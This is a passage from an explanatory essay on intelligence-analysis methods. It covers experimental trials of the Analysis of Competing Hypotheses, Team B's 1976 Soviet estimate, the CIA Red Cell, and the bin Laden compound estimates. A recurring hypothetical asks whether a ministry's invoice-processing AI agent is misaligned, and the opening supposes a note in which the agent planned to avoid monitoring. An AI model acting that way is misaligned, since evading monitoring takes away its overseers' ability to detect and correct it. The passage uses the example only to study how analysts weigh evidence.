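Misalignment did well in the matrix because nothing contradicted it, but a hypothesis flexible enough to fit any observation will never get a minus. A score based only on minuses can also leave out evidence for misalignment. If the engineers found a note in which the agent planned to avoid monitoring, and marked it as neutral for the other two explanations, no score would change. Better staff or software would not fix this, because a language model could fill in every cell accurately and still reach the wrong ranking if it counted only the minuses.

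A defender of ACH could reply that a careful analyst would have given items 1 and 2 a minus under both the loose instruction hypothesis and the misalignment hypothesis, because both items are unlikely if either hypothesis is true. The scores would then be −1, −3 and −2, and the right hypothesis would rank first. That is a fair objection to this matrix, but it also shows how much the ranking depends on what "inconsistent" means. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, point out that ACH has no criteria for deciding what counts as inconsistent.

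The strength of a minus is just as loosely defined. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count weakly against hypothesis A and three items count somewhat more strongly against B. All three score A at −5. The first uses −2 freely, scores B at −6 and ranks A first. The second saves −2 for extreme cases, scores B at −3 and ranks B first. The third gives B two scores of −2 and one of −1, which also total −5, and ends with a tie.

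Heuer knew that counting minuses gave only a rough ranking. He told analysts to make the decision themselves and to revise the matrix if they disagreed with it. He also suggested, as an option, writing in each cell the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true, which supplies everything Bayes' rule needs except the prior. British Defence Intelligence has moved toward this approach. According to Dhami and colleagues, it still uses the name ACH in its manual but tells analysts to score how likely each item of evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores, so supporting evidence also counts.

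### The explosion on the USS Iowa

The Air Force sergeant Robert Folker ran an early test of ACH with intelligence analysts, and accounts of the results conflict. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reported that ACH had offered a significant advantage over less formal approaches. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, called the results mixed because ACH had helped analysts find the right answer to one problem but not to another.

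Cheikes and his colleagues then ran their own experiment on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. It was published in a journal in 2008, with Paul Lehner as first author. The participants were 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. Each read 60 pieces of evidence about a 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa. Nobody has settled whether a crewman rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction caused a spark, or the gun captain planted a device.

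Twelve participants filled in an Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) matrix as they read the evidence, and twelve read it without one. The researchers ordered the evidence so that the first half favoured ramming and sabotage as causes, while the whole set favoured friction. After all 60 items, both groups still thought ramming was the most likely cause, and ACH had not made people significantly more willing to change their minds.

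The researchers also checked whether confidence in a hypothesis predicted how favourably people rated the next batch of evidence for it. A correlation of 0 would mean no such bias, and a correlation of 1 would mean the strongest possible bias. Among people with no experience of analysis, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and only 0.19 with it. Among people with experience, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

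The encouraging result for novices rests on twelve people, seven who used ACH and five who did not. The comparison was also slightly unfair, because the control group rated the evidence only after reading all of it. The researchers found no effect of this delay among the experienced participants, but they could not check for one among the novices. It is still plausible that ACH helped novices more, because a procedure for avoiding bias can best help people who are badly biased, and the experienced analysts were much less biased to begin with.

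### Fifty British analysts and four tribes

A larger trial involved 50 analysts attending a training course at a British intelligence organisation, with an average of 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly assigned 25 of them to have a half-day of ACH training first and use the method on the task. The other 25 worked however they liked and had the training afterwards.

The task concerned a captured man from a fictional region with four tribes, which made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the population. The analysts knew twelve facts about him, such as his language and clothing, and how common each was in each tribe. He had taken a truth serum, so the analysts could assume he was not lying. If the twelve facts are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 8, 15, 46 and 31 per cent for the four tribes.

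Dhami and colleagues studied the analysts' written work. Some comparisons include fewer than 25 people because not everyone's method was clear enough to classify.

| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how diagnostic each item was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked whether the conclusion was sensitive to assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
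| Applied their scoring rule consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Ranked two or more tribes equal | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe as most likely | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

ACH did get analysts to ask which evidence was diagnostic and what would happen if an assumption failed, and those are good habits. It also seems to have distracted them from the population shares, which are the priors in this problem and which none of the eight steps mentions. Nineteen of the 25 disregarded Heuer's rule about minuses and counted evidence for each tribe as well as against it. Only five followed the rule. The trial therefore shows how ACH performs as trained analysts use it, which is what an agency paying for the training needs to know. It is weaker evidence of what the procedure would achieve if people followed it.

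Afterwards each analyst gave a probability for every tribe. The four probabilities should add up to 100 per cent, but their sum averaged 154 per cent without ACH and 177 per cent with it. The average error, the gap between an analyst's probability and the Bayesian one, was 21 percentage points without ACH and 26 with it. Both differences could be due to chance. The confidence interval for the difference in error runs from 2 points in ACH's favour to 11 against it, so the trial does not establish that ACH does harm, but it makes more than a small benefit unlikely on this task.

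ACH analysts were much better at judging which facts were useful. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the control group. Yet those who rated the facts well were no more accurate than those who rated them badly. The researchers tentatively suggest that working across the rows teaches people to judge each piece of evidence, but that adding up the minuses then ignores what they have learned.

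### Correcting the numbers afterwards

The same researchers tried improving the analysts' probabilities by arithmetic. They adjusted each analyst's four figures as little as possible to make them add up to 100 per cent, which cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts brought the error down to 9 points, 61 per cent below the original. Averaging the figures of three analysts was enough to get most of the gain from averaging.

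These figures are less impressive than they look. Giving every tribe 25 per cent, without reading any of the evidence, would have produced an error of 13.5 points, less than the typical analyst's after correction. Using the tribes' population shares would have produced an error of 9.5 points, nearly as low as that of all 50 analysts together. When the researchers averaged random numbers, the error fell by a similar amount to when they averaged the analysts' judgments, because averaging pulls any set of figures towards the middle. But averaging also improved the analysts' ranking of the tribes, which it did not do for random numbers, so the analysts' judgments contained some real information.

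The first correction, rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 100 per cent, takes little effort and would help in a briefing on AI. Suppose an engineer gives misalignment a probability of 8 per cent, in a list of explanations whose probabilities add up to 154 per cent. Dividing by 1.54 lowers the 8 per cent to about 5.2 per cent. The two figures fall on either side of the ministry's threshold of about 5.5 per cent, so they support different decisions. Averaging the experts' estimates needs more care because it hides how much they disagree.

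### Trials with vaguer evidence

Intelligence officers rarely get their evidence as exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates a more realistic task. In each of six cases, they had to decide whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. Their evidence was a background check that called one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and claims from two informants, each with a NATO grade for reliability. About half the participants used ACH with the scoring scheme of a common software version, which gives a minus more weight when the evidence is credible and relevant. The others used no technique.

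Before the first case, participants stated the probability they attached to each phrase and grade. The researchers could then calculate what each person should conclude from their own figures. Suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75 per cent, and trusts a poorly graded informant 55 per cent of the time and the best informant 95 per cent. If the first two sources point to a street artist and the best informant points to a gang member, that person should put the probability of a gang member at 84 per cent.

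ACH did not bring people's answers closer to those implied by their own figures. People were far too cautious with or without ACH, giving probabilities on average 13 points away from fifty-fifty when their own figures implied 33. The cases came in pairs that were identical except that the two hypotheses were swapped, so a consistent person would give mirror-image answers. The answers within a pair differed by 22 points with ACH and 18 without, and the gap between these two figures is on the border of statistical significance. In the ACH matrices, evidence that people had called fifty-fifty still moved the scores about a third as much as evidence they had called certain.

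Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment in which people acting as analysts gave less coherent probabilities after using ACH than before. When two pieces of evidence always occurred together, so that the second added nothing, ACH users tended to count both, and making the overlap more obvious made this worse. A matrix with a row for every report could therefore make a few sources look like many, as the president's daily briefs on Iraq could.

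A 2019 trial tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office teaches to British intelligence staff. ACH had no statistically significant effect on how many participants showed confirmation bias or were influenced by the order in which evidence arrived. The possibility that somebody was lying had the largest effect on whether participants believed a piece of information.

In another trial, 191 law students worked on a criminal case and chose what further evidence to collect. Students trained in ACH behaved like those who had only read about cognitive bias, and both groups looked mainly for evidence that might clear the suspect. Only about a third of the ACH-trained students reported using the matrix.

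Two researchers have since reviewed seven articles on six of these experiments. They concluded that ACH as a whole had little or no benefit for judgment and might even harm it, although parts of it might help. They advised agencies not to make it compulsory. One reviewer had helped run several of the trials, but the 2019 trial and the one with law students, which other researchers ran, support the same conclusion.

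Findings from experiments with students and the public may not apply to professionals, but *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a meta-analysis of how the order of evidence affects judgment, found no compelling evidence that order effects work differently in intelligence analysis. The size of the task is a more serious limitation. Heuer designed ACH for problems too large to keep in one's head, and a problem with twelve facts may not be large enough to need it. This weakens Dhami and colleagues' argument that if ACH does not help with a neat problem, it can hardly help with a messy one. Only the Iowa experiment, with its 60 items, came close to the conditions for which agencies recommend ACH, and it had the fewest participants.

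### How biased are analysts in the first place?

Advocates of ACH assume that analysts left to themselves will look mainly at evidence for their favourite hypothesis. A 2024 study tested that assumption with 62 analysts and officer cadets from the Dutch armed forces who had not learned ACH for the task. They worked on problems with two hypotheses and twelve items of evidence, designed so that different ways of weighing the evidence led to different answers.

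Most participants (66 per cent) weighed the evidence on both sides. Only 19 per cent relied on supporting evidence alone, the bias ACH is meant to correct, and 15 per cent relied on contrary evidence alone, the approach recommended in ACH. The researchers then changed how credible some of the evidence was. Almost all of those who weighed both sides (98 per cent) changed their answers accordingly, compared with 73 per cent of those who relied only on supporting evidence and 33 per cent of the nine people who relied only on contrary evidence.

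If this is typical, ACH training would replace a good strategy with a worse one for most analysts. The trial of 50 British analysts fits that reading, since hardly anyone in either group relied on supporting evidence alone. But the Dutch participants were given both hypotheses, with each item of evidence already labelled as consistent or inconsistent, so they could not show the kind of bias that mattered most in 2002, when analysts dismissed sources who contradicted them.

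The same researchers tested the layout of the matrix on 161 students and staff at a British university. They gave everyone the same information, either in Heuer's layout, with the hypotheses across the top, or in a matrix with the hypotheses down the side, or as paragraphs. People who saw the hypotheses down the side were the least likely to rely only on supporting evidence. That layout puts all the evidence about a hypothesis in one row, which may be easier to read than jumping between columns. A single result is not enough to base a training course on, but an agency could test it cheaply.

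### More favourable results

Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, was more favorable to ACH. Coulthart reviewed research on twelve structured techniques, using a random sample from more than 2,000 studies, and found moderate to strong evidence for three of them: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. The review predates the larger trials of ACH. It also casts doubt on ACH's distinctive rule, which is to look for evidence against a hypothesis, because weighing evidence by its importance seemed to matter more. A small experiment with 21 graduate students had a similar result.

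Coulthart also surveyed 80 analysts at one American agency, and a third said they never used the techniques. Those under more time pressure were not significantly less likely to use them, although analysts told RAND that the techniques were too slow. Analysts used the techniques more if they had been trained in them or thought them valuable. Lack of time may be partly an excuse for avoiding methods that analysts don't find useful.

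A more recent review of three techniques found experimental support for brainstorming and devil's advocacy but none for ACH. In brainstorming, people produce more ideas if they first work alone and then pool their lists than if they start as a group. Heuer's step 1, which has a group think of hypotheses together, would probably work better if members first listed their own. Coulthart likewise found that meeting face to face reduced creativity and that conflict within a group tended to improve its analysis.

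TRACE, a newer method, is a web application that offers people several aids to reasoning without making them follow a fixed order. Its developers compared it with unaided reasoning and with a technique that had a set sequence of steps. Online volunteers with university degrees produced better reasoning with TRACE than with either alternative. The comparison is only loosely relevant to ACH because, unlike ACH, the step-by-step technique had no matrix and counted supporting evidence.

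*Improving Analytic Reasoning via Crowdsourcing and Structured Analytic Techniques* reports the largest effect. It introduces an online platform where groups of analysts reason together and draft a report, using a new technique called Contending Analyses. Professional analysts wrote better-reasoned reports on the platform than with their organisations' usual methods, by 1.37 standard deviations, which is very large for research of this kind. If the scores follow a bell curve, a report from the platform would beat an ordinary one about 83 per cent of the time. The platform combined group work, new software and a new technique, so the technique's share of the improvement is unknown.

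Both sets of researchers tested tools they had built themselves, and both measured the quality of the reasoning without establishing whether the conclusions were more often true. RAND's readers did much the same when they graded finished reports. Good reasoning is useful, especially when an official needs to see why experts disagree, but the British trial shows why it shouldn't be treated as a substitute for accuracy. Its ACH group showed several signs of better reasoning but was right no more often.

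### ACH as a record of reasoning

Many defenders of ACH say that accuracy is the wrong test. Heuer argued in a 2009 lecture that researchers should judge such techniques by the quality of the analysis, because an assessment can be sound and still turn out wrong. On this view, ACH is meant to bring out hypotheses that people would otherwise miss and to leave what he called an "audit trail" that others can inspect. The argument has some force, but it defends a narrower claim than the original one. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes the method as "surprisingly effective, proven" and says that it raises the odds of getting the right answer. The American government's handbook calls it highly effective for large amounts of data, without citing evidence.

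Few trials have measured whether ACH helps people think of new hypotheses, which is the benefit its defenders have in mind, because in most trials the researchers supplied the hypotheses. Dhami and colleagues mention two small studies of 27 junior engineers that counted how many hypotheses people thought of. In those studies, ACH did not consistently outperform two other techniques, neither of which was mainly meant for testing hypotheses. It is therefore unclear whether ACH could have prevented the stage 1 failure over Iraq's chemical and biological weapons.

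The British trial did measure transparency, and found it poor. An audit trail is useful only if it leads to the conclusion, and 9 of the 25 ACH analysts reached a conclusion that did not match their own revised matrix. Only one of them applied the scoring rule consistently. A manager who checked such a matrix would learn how the analyst had rated the evidence, but could easily be misled about why the analyst had chosen one tribe over another. Extending ACH might fix some of this. In a study of 20 students, a version that asked people to state their premises and answer critical questions made their assumptions more explicit and their reasoning easier to repeat than ordinary ACH did.

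Heuer also claimed a matrix can show analysts exactly where they disagree. This is the matrix's most promising use in a briefing on rival hypotheses, and it doesn't depend on adding up the minuses. Suppose two engineers fill in the matrix for the invoice agent separately, and their ratings differ only on item 4. One believes new permissions take effect at once, and the other believes they take effect overnight. At least part of their dispute about misalignment is then a question about the ministry's software that somebody can answer in an afternoon.

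There is little research on whether ACH works in groups. In the one experiment on group use that Dhami and colleagues describe, nine teams of three students all used a shared version of ACH. Confirmation bias appeared in every kind of team, but it was weaker where the members had started with different beliefs. The experiment had few teams and none worked without ACH, so it cannot separate the effect of ACH from the effect of working with those teammates.

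## Team B in 1976 and the CIA Red Cell after 2001

Structured techniques ask analysts to challenge their own conclusions, but an agency can also give that job to a separate red team. In 1976 the US government had a group of outsiders, known as Team B, spend twelve weeks attacking its official estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. In September 2001 the CIA created the Red Cell, a small unit of government analysts that has sent unconventional papers to senior officials ever since.

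### How Team B got its members

By 1975, President Ford's board of outside intelligence advisers thought the official estimates understated the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. They proposed a "competitive analysis", in which outsiders would study the same secret data as the agencies' own analysts. William Colby, then head of the CIA, put them off with the support of the other agencies' chiefs. They asked again in April 1976, and Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), members of the board then took an active part in choosing the outsiders.

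The exercise had three panels of outsiders. One assessed the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another assessed the strength of Soviet air defences, and the third assessed what Soviet leaders wanted. "Team B" usually means the third panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. Its members acknowledged in their report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), that they had been "deliberately selected" from experts who took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did.

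Team B's task was equally one-sided. The members had to determine whether they could make a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates suggested, and nobody set up a panel to ask whether the aims were more modest. The minutes of *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) show that on 18 August the members agreed to produce a "lawyer's brief" and that the estimates rested on unwarranted assumptions, such as that the Soviet military effort was basically defensive. The CIA did not expect to complete the team's library of documents until five days later. Some members already knew earlier estimates from their government careers, so they had some basis for their judgment, but they do seem to have started from a conclusion.

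### Two readings of the same data

Team B argued that the agencies had counted Soviet weapons fairly well but misunderstood their purpose. Satellites and listening devices could detect missiles but couldn't show why the Soviets had built them. In Team B's view, analysts had therefore assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, an error known as mirror-imaging. Most Americans regarded nuclear war as suicide for both sides and wanted missiles only to deter an attack. Team B believed that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war, and that they were seeking superiority in every branch of the military as a step towards world domination.

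The three panels and the agencies' analysts drafted separately, then met for three formal debates. The Senate committee found real exchange on the technical questions, where the outsiders contributed constructively, but little on Soviet aims. This is partly because engineers can argue about a guidance system from test data, whereas almost any weapon can be interpreted as defensive or offensive. Paul Warnke, an arms-control official quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, thought it should have been obvious that an outside analysis of Soviet objectives could achieve nothing useful. The agencies also sent fairly junior specialists to debate retired generals and ambassadors.

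Two members of Team B disagreed about Soviet aims at a meeting on 8 September. General Daniel Graham said that the Soviet Union was building forces to fight a war and got deterrence as a fringe benefit. General John Vogt thought Soviet leaders would rather avoid war, and wanted forces so strong that the United States would hesitate to use nuclear weapons to defend territory. The summary of the final report includes both ideas as parts of one Soviet strategy, without indicating that the two men had disagreed about which mattered more. Although Team B's purpose was to restore a missing hypothesis, this omission was a small stage 3 loss within the group itself.

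### What later events showed

The Senate committee declined to judge whose estimate was right. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who defended Team B, objected that nobody can assess an estimate's quality without asking whether it was accurate. His objection was reasonable, and some of the claims are now easier to check.

The team's best evidence was the agencies' own record of three errors in the same direction, which is a good reason to suspect a faulty assumption. In 1964 the estimators saw no reason to believe that the Soviet Union wanted to match the United States in intercontinental missiles. By 1967 or 1968 they conceded that it might be aiming at parity, but they didn't treat superiority as a serious possibility until 1974 and 1975. By then, as Wallop noted, the Soviet Union had substantially more of these missiles than the United States.

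Team B's own forecasts did less well. It expected the Soviet Union to have produced perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. It also warned that the Soviet threat might peak between 1980 and 1983, a warning too vague to score.

Team B's worst argument was about whether the Soviet Union could track American missile submarines. The agencies had found no sign that it could do so by means other than sound. Team B found this absence "difficult to understand" after so much Soviet research, and suggested that such a system might already be in use. But failing to find a secret system can't make its existence more likely. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the system exists, and a 50 per cent chance that it would escape detection if it did. Finding nothing should then lower the chance that it exists to about 18 per cent. Team B had a better case when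 it objected to a ten-year forecast that left almost no chance of a Soviet success.

The evidence on Soviet intentions is mixed. After the Cold War, the American researcher John Hines and his colleagues interviewed former Soviet officers. The officers confirmed that the general staff had planned to fight a nuclear war if one came and had not adopted the American doctrine of mutual assured destruction. But they also said Soviet leaders understood how devastating such a war would be and badly wanted to avoid it. Team B was right about the planning but largely wrong to infer from it that Soviet leaders were confident of winning.

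### A correction or a second story

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought the selection of Team B's members was reasonable. The board wanted to know why past estimates had been misleading, so it picked people who had disagreed with them. Moynihan suggested that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used analysts who doubted the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead then. The official estimate needed a challenge. The Senate committee found the estimate's discussion of Soviet objectives too brief to be useful, and Wallop complained that dissenting agencies had for years been confined to "little footnotes". The introduction to the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints parts of the report, claims more broadly that some of the flaws Team B identified still affect American assessments.

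Senator Gary Hart saw the exercise as cover for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. Even if he was wrong about the motives, the selection of members was a problem. The Senate committee concluded that it had predetermined the outcome, and a verdict that everyone can predict from the panel's membership provides little evidence about Soviet aims. Suppose a president sees a 50 per cent chance that Soviet aims are more ambitious than the estimate suggests. If a panel of pessimists would report "more ambitious" 95 per cent of the time when that is true and 90 per cent of the time when it is false, their verdict should raise his probability only to 51 per cent. If a more balanced panel would report it 80 per cent of the time when true and 20 per cent when false, the same verdict should raise his probability to 80 per cent.

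The president could still learn from the pessimists' arguments by examining them one by one, just as a judge can learn from a lawyer's brief if he knows it is a brief and hears the other side. Team B openly described how its members had been chosen, but it didn't follow its own advice to the agencies, which was to lay out each reasonable interpretation of the evidence in their key judgments, discuss the case for and against it, and assess its likelihood. In its own report, Team B found "little reasonable doubt" that Soviet leaders wanted the greatest possible superiority. The agencies' estimates had hardly considered an offensive Soviet strategy, which was a stage 1 failure. Team B corrected that failure, but its report also presented a single narrative.

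### How the report reached the public

On 2 December 1976 Pipes told the team that he would urge the board to make the report available as widely as possible. A CIA official had already refused to declassify it. Members discussed publishing articles without secret material, and Paul Wolfowitz worried that selective leaks would be used to discredit them. On 26 December *The New York Times* reported on the exercise and included a claim that Team B had turned the official estimate around by 180 degrees. The Senate committee called that claim incorrect and never established who had leaked the story. Hart thought the leaks favoured Team B, while Wallop said it was innuendo to suggest that the team had benefited.

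Whoever was responsible, newspaper readers got a garbled version of one side. In early 1978 Moynihan wrote that the team's view had gone "from heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy". Paul Nitze, one of its advisers, helped to found the Committee on the Present Danger, a pressure group, and Powerbase's *Team B* notes that a number of the conservatives it brought together later worked for President Reagan. Through these people, the report could plausibly have contributed to the military build-up of the 1980s, the subject of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Team B: The trillion dollar experiment*. But the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, and many Americans would have wanted a bigger military budget even without Team B.

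### The Red Cell

CIA director George Tenet ordered the creation of the Red Cell around midnight on 12 September 2001. Micah Zenko, a researcher who interviewed more than 200 people for a book on red teams, describes the order in an extract reposted by the blog Isegoria. Tenet wanted to hear what others weren't telling him, and he wanted the papers to make senior officials uncomfortable.

The Red Cell began with six or seven people, picked for creativity and analytical skill. They included junior and senior CIA analysts, a CIA case officer and an analyst from the National Security Agency, but by design no expert on terrorism. Zenko argued at an event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team* that experts know an issue in detail but are the least likely to see another way of framing it. Selecting people for their ability instead of their conclusions avoids Team B's problem,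 though it creates other gaps. Carmen Medina, a senior CIA analyst, thought the early Red Cell was too male and too white, and therefore missed some perspectives from the developing world.

The Red Cell's papers were about three pages long, with titles such as "The View from Usama's Cave". Ordinary intelligence papers circulate among the agencies until everyone accepts the wording, which softens their claims. A Red Cell paper needed one person's signature and almost always got it. Each carried a notice that its purpose was to provoke thought "rather than to provide authoritative assessment". Report 86 came out on 9 October 2002, just over a year after the unit began, so the numbering suggests one paper every four or five days. The unit concentrated on terrorism at first, but Clement's history of cooperation between the agencies records that it later covered most regions and subjects.

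### What the Red Cell wrote about Iraq

The CIA has released several Red Cell papers written in the months before the Iraq war, the first a week after the agencies printed the 2002 estimate. In them, the Red Cell speculated freely about what Saddam Hussein might do but assumed that he had chemical and biological weapons.

*How Saddam Might Draw Out a WMD-less Fight* (2002) came close to the missing hypothesis, that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. It described a war in which Iraq used no such weapons, but only because Saddam Hussein chose to fight with guerrillas in the cities and by flooding the land. The paper did not mention that a war without chemical attacks would look much the same if he had no such weapons to use.

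Three months later, *Saddam's Eleventh Hour Options* (2003) suggested that he might "discover" some hidden material and hand over a token amount while concealing the rest. *If Saddam Escapes His Box* (2003), dated 14 February, considered what it would mean if Iraq produced documents accounting for its missing weapons, and treated this as a ruse to delay the invasion. A government that had destroyed its weapons might well have produced the same documents, so readers of the paper would have been prepared to dismiss true evidence as a trick. The paper's introduction states that the CIA's Iraq analysts had been asked for the assessment, which suggests that the Red Cell was not always independent of the people it was meant to challenge.

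The unit did better on the occupation. Someone had asked it whether the American occupations of Germany and Japan were useful precedents. *Occupied Iraq* (2002) answered that both countries had national unity and modern industry to rebuild on, while Iraq was a recent creation with deep regional divisions and ambitious neighbours. It suggested that British rule in Egypt and Iraq, or the recent interventions in the Balkans and Afghanistan, might be more useful precedents, and it left open whether foreigners should govern directly or through local politicians. The United States governed Iraq directly for more than a year after the invasion. Since the paper had not ruled that out, the choice is no evidence of whether the occupation's planners had read it.

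These are a handful of more than a hundred papers, so a paper that is still secret may have questioned whether the weapons existed. That is unlikely, because the Senate inquiry of 2004 found that the agencies had not used their red teams to test the assumption that Iraq was armed. The Red Cell was free to write about almost anything and did write about Iraq, but it asked a different question.

### Readers and results

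There is good evidence that senior officials read the papers. Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, and Stephen Hadley, a former national security adviser, told Zenko they read every one they received. Richard Haass, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff when the unit began, also read them and found them a change from ordinary intelligence. Gates joined the cabinet only in late 2006, so he was probably recalling later papers.

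Evidence that the papers changed an assessment is much harder to find. When Haass raised the problem of red-team findings that get no further than an inbox, Zenko cited Gates and Hadley, who valued the papers for making them think differently "even if for a moment". Zenko added that the effect is often temporary because people return to their desks and their old habits of thought. Philip Mudd, then a senior counterterrorism analyst at the CIA, didn't object to the papers but would ask what exactly the authors wanted him to do with them. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Secret’ CIA memo on WikiLeaks is not very revelatory* (2010) compared a leaked paper, about foreigners coming to see America as an exporter of terrorism, to a think tank's musings.

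A CIA manager could test whether a Red Cell paper influenced the main analysts by recording their probabilities before and after they read it. A change would not show that the new probabilities were better, but it would be more informative than a list of satisfied readers.

### Choices for anyone setting up a challenge

| Choice | Team B | Red Cell |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Outsiders already known for a darker view | Government analysts picked for creativity, with few subject experts |
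| Evidence | The data behind the official estimate | Existing intelligence reports |
| Contact with the main analysts | Three formal debates | No need for their agreement |
| First readers | The board that had asked for the exercise | Senior officials |

The organisers of later challenges, including the red-team review of the bin Laden evidence in 2011 and Israel's permanent challenge unit, had to make the same choices. Choosing the challengers is the easiest part to get wrong. The Senate committee wanted panels with a broad range of expert opinion, but a mixed panel may compromise on a bland text. Wallop preferred competing teams that each made the best case the evidence allowed. A ministry debating whether its invoice agent is misaligned could follow him by recruiting one challenger who thinks the official probability is too low and another who thinks it too high. It would then learn something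 from which challenger had the better arguments.

Access to the same files doesn't guarantee a useful challenge. Jami Miscik, who helped to found the Red Cell, wanted people who could combine existing reports in new ways. That can produce new hypotheses about an enemy's plans, but it doesn't correct false reports. Questioning whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction required going back to the sources, which is hard for generalists who write roughly one paper a week.

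Neither arrangement seems to have obliged the main analysts to answer in writing. An intelligence official's draft assessment from February 1977, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, considered whether to discard Team B's report or treat it as "a useful but unsteady step in the right direction", but the estimate was already finished by then. The Red Cell didn't have to coordinate its papers with other analysts, which kept them sharp but also made them easy to ignore. The main analysts could be asked for a short written reply before the decision, stating which points they accept and what evidence would settle the rest. In the invoice case, the engineers might have to check the log's clock before they could answer.

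Whoever controls distribution can keep decision-makers from seeing both views. Team B wanted future teams to report directly to the president, without the agencies being able to revise the text. That would stop the agencies from burying a challenge, but the president might read it without their reply. Haass had the opposite worry about the Red Cell, that officials can dismiss a paper once they know it comes from people paid to be contrary. Wallop mentioned a format that the estimates had recently adopted, in which dissenters set out their view in parallel with the main text. This avoids much of the trouble because an official who opens the document sees both views.

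## The bin Laden compound in 2011: several probabilities before one president

In spring 2011 President Obama heard believers and sceptics argue in the same room about whether Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Advisers gave him probabilities ranging from 30 or 40 per cent to 95 per cent. He ordered a raid on 29 April, and American commandos found bin Laden there and killed him.

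### The evidence and the estimates

The CIA had found the compound by following a courier who once worked for bin Laden. Michael Morell, then the agency's deputy director, lists the evidence in CBS News' *Retired Admiral Bill McRaven and Michael Morell on the Raid*. The outer walls were 12 to 18 feet high, and even the third-floor terrace had a wall that blocked the view. The house had no telephone or internet, the residents burned their rubbish, and the children didn't go to school. One family never went out, and its size and the children's ages matched what the CIA expected of bin Laden's family.

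Most of these facts did little to distinguish bin Laden from a drug dealer or a rich recluse, who might also want high walls and privacy. The CIA then learned that the courier still worked for al-Qaeda. That made a drug dealer much less likely, but the hidden man could still have been another senior terrorist. In late 2010 the analysts told the president there was a "high probability" that the courier was harbouring bin Laden. The phrase did not show how much estimates differed within the CIA. According to a press report, *US Rolled Dice in bin Laden Raid*, some CIA analysts put the chances at 60 per cent around that time and others at 80.

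In March 2011 the president asked his advisers to set out the uncertainty as clearly as they could. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects the figures from journalists' accounts of that meeting. The table adds a review from the last week of April.

| Source of the estimate | Probability that bin Laden was there |
|---|---|
| Leader of the CIA team hunting him | 95% |
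| Most people at the March meeting | about 80% |
| Michael Morell | 60% |
| Lowest figures at the March meeting | 30% or 40% |
| Late review team | 40% to 60% |

These figures are less reliable than they look. The planners put almost nothing in writing, and two participants, Admiral William McRaven and the White House official Nicholas Rasmussen, warn in CTC Sentinel's *A View from the CT Foxhole* that memories of the order of events may be wrong. The journalist Mark Bowden, whose book supplied most of the March figures, told WFSU (2012) that some reviewers had given estimates as low as 20 per cent. Friedman and Zeckhauser attribute the lowest March figures to a red team, but McRaven places the red team's report in late April, so the accounts may have merged two groups of sceptics.

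The late review team was set up for this one case, unlike the CIA's permanent Red Cell. McRaven recalls that the president asked Mike Leiter, head of the National Counterterrorism Center, to review the CIA's intelligence. In WAMC's *The Manhunt to Capture Osama bin Laden* (2012), the journalist Peter Bergen describes a narrower task, in which people new to the case had to argue that bin Laden did not live there. As with Team B, the instructions affect how much the verdict is worth. If the team was told to argue against the CIA, its estimate of 40 per cent is almost reassuring.

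Bergen says the lower figures surprised some people, because people want to grow more certain as a decision approaches. But analysts who expect to raise their probability next month should raise it now, so an honest estimate should not drift predictably in either direction. A late fall does not mean that something has gone wrong.

### Same evidence, different experience

Morell thought the advisers' past experience explained their disagreement, since they had all seen the same intelligence. He had worked on the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons, and he told Bowden that the evidence for those weapons had been much stronger than the evidence that bin Laden was in Abbottabad. Hot Air's *Obama planned to try Bin Laden in federal court if he surrendered* (2012) quotes a passage in which he added that even a human source who placed bin Laden in the compound would not have raised his estimate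 above 60 per cent.

Taken literally, that is odd, because he was already at 60 per cent and a direct witness should raise his estimate. He may have been thinking less about this compound than about how often the agencies are right when a case looks this good. Caution about human sources was also a reasonable lesson from Iraq, where one of them, Curve Ball, had misled the agencies. The team leader had followed the trail closely, which could have given him a better feel for the evidence or made him too attached to his conclusion.

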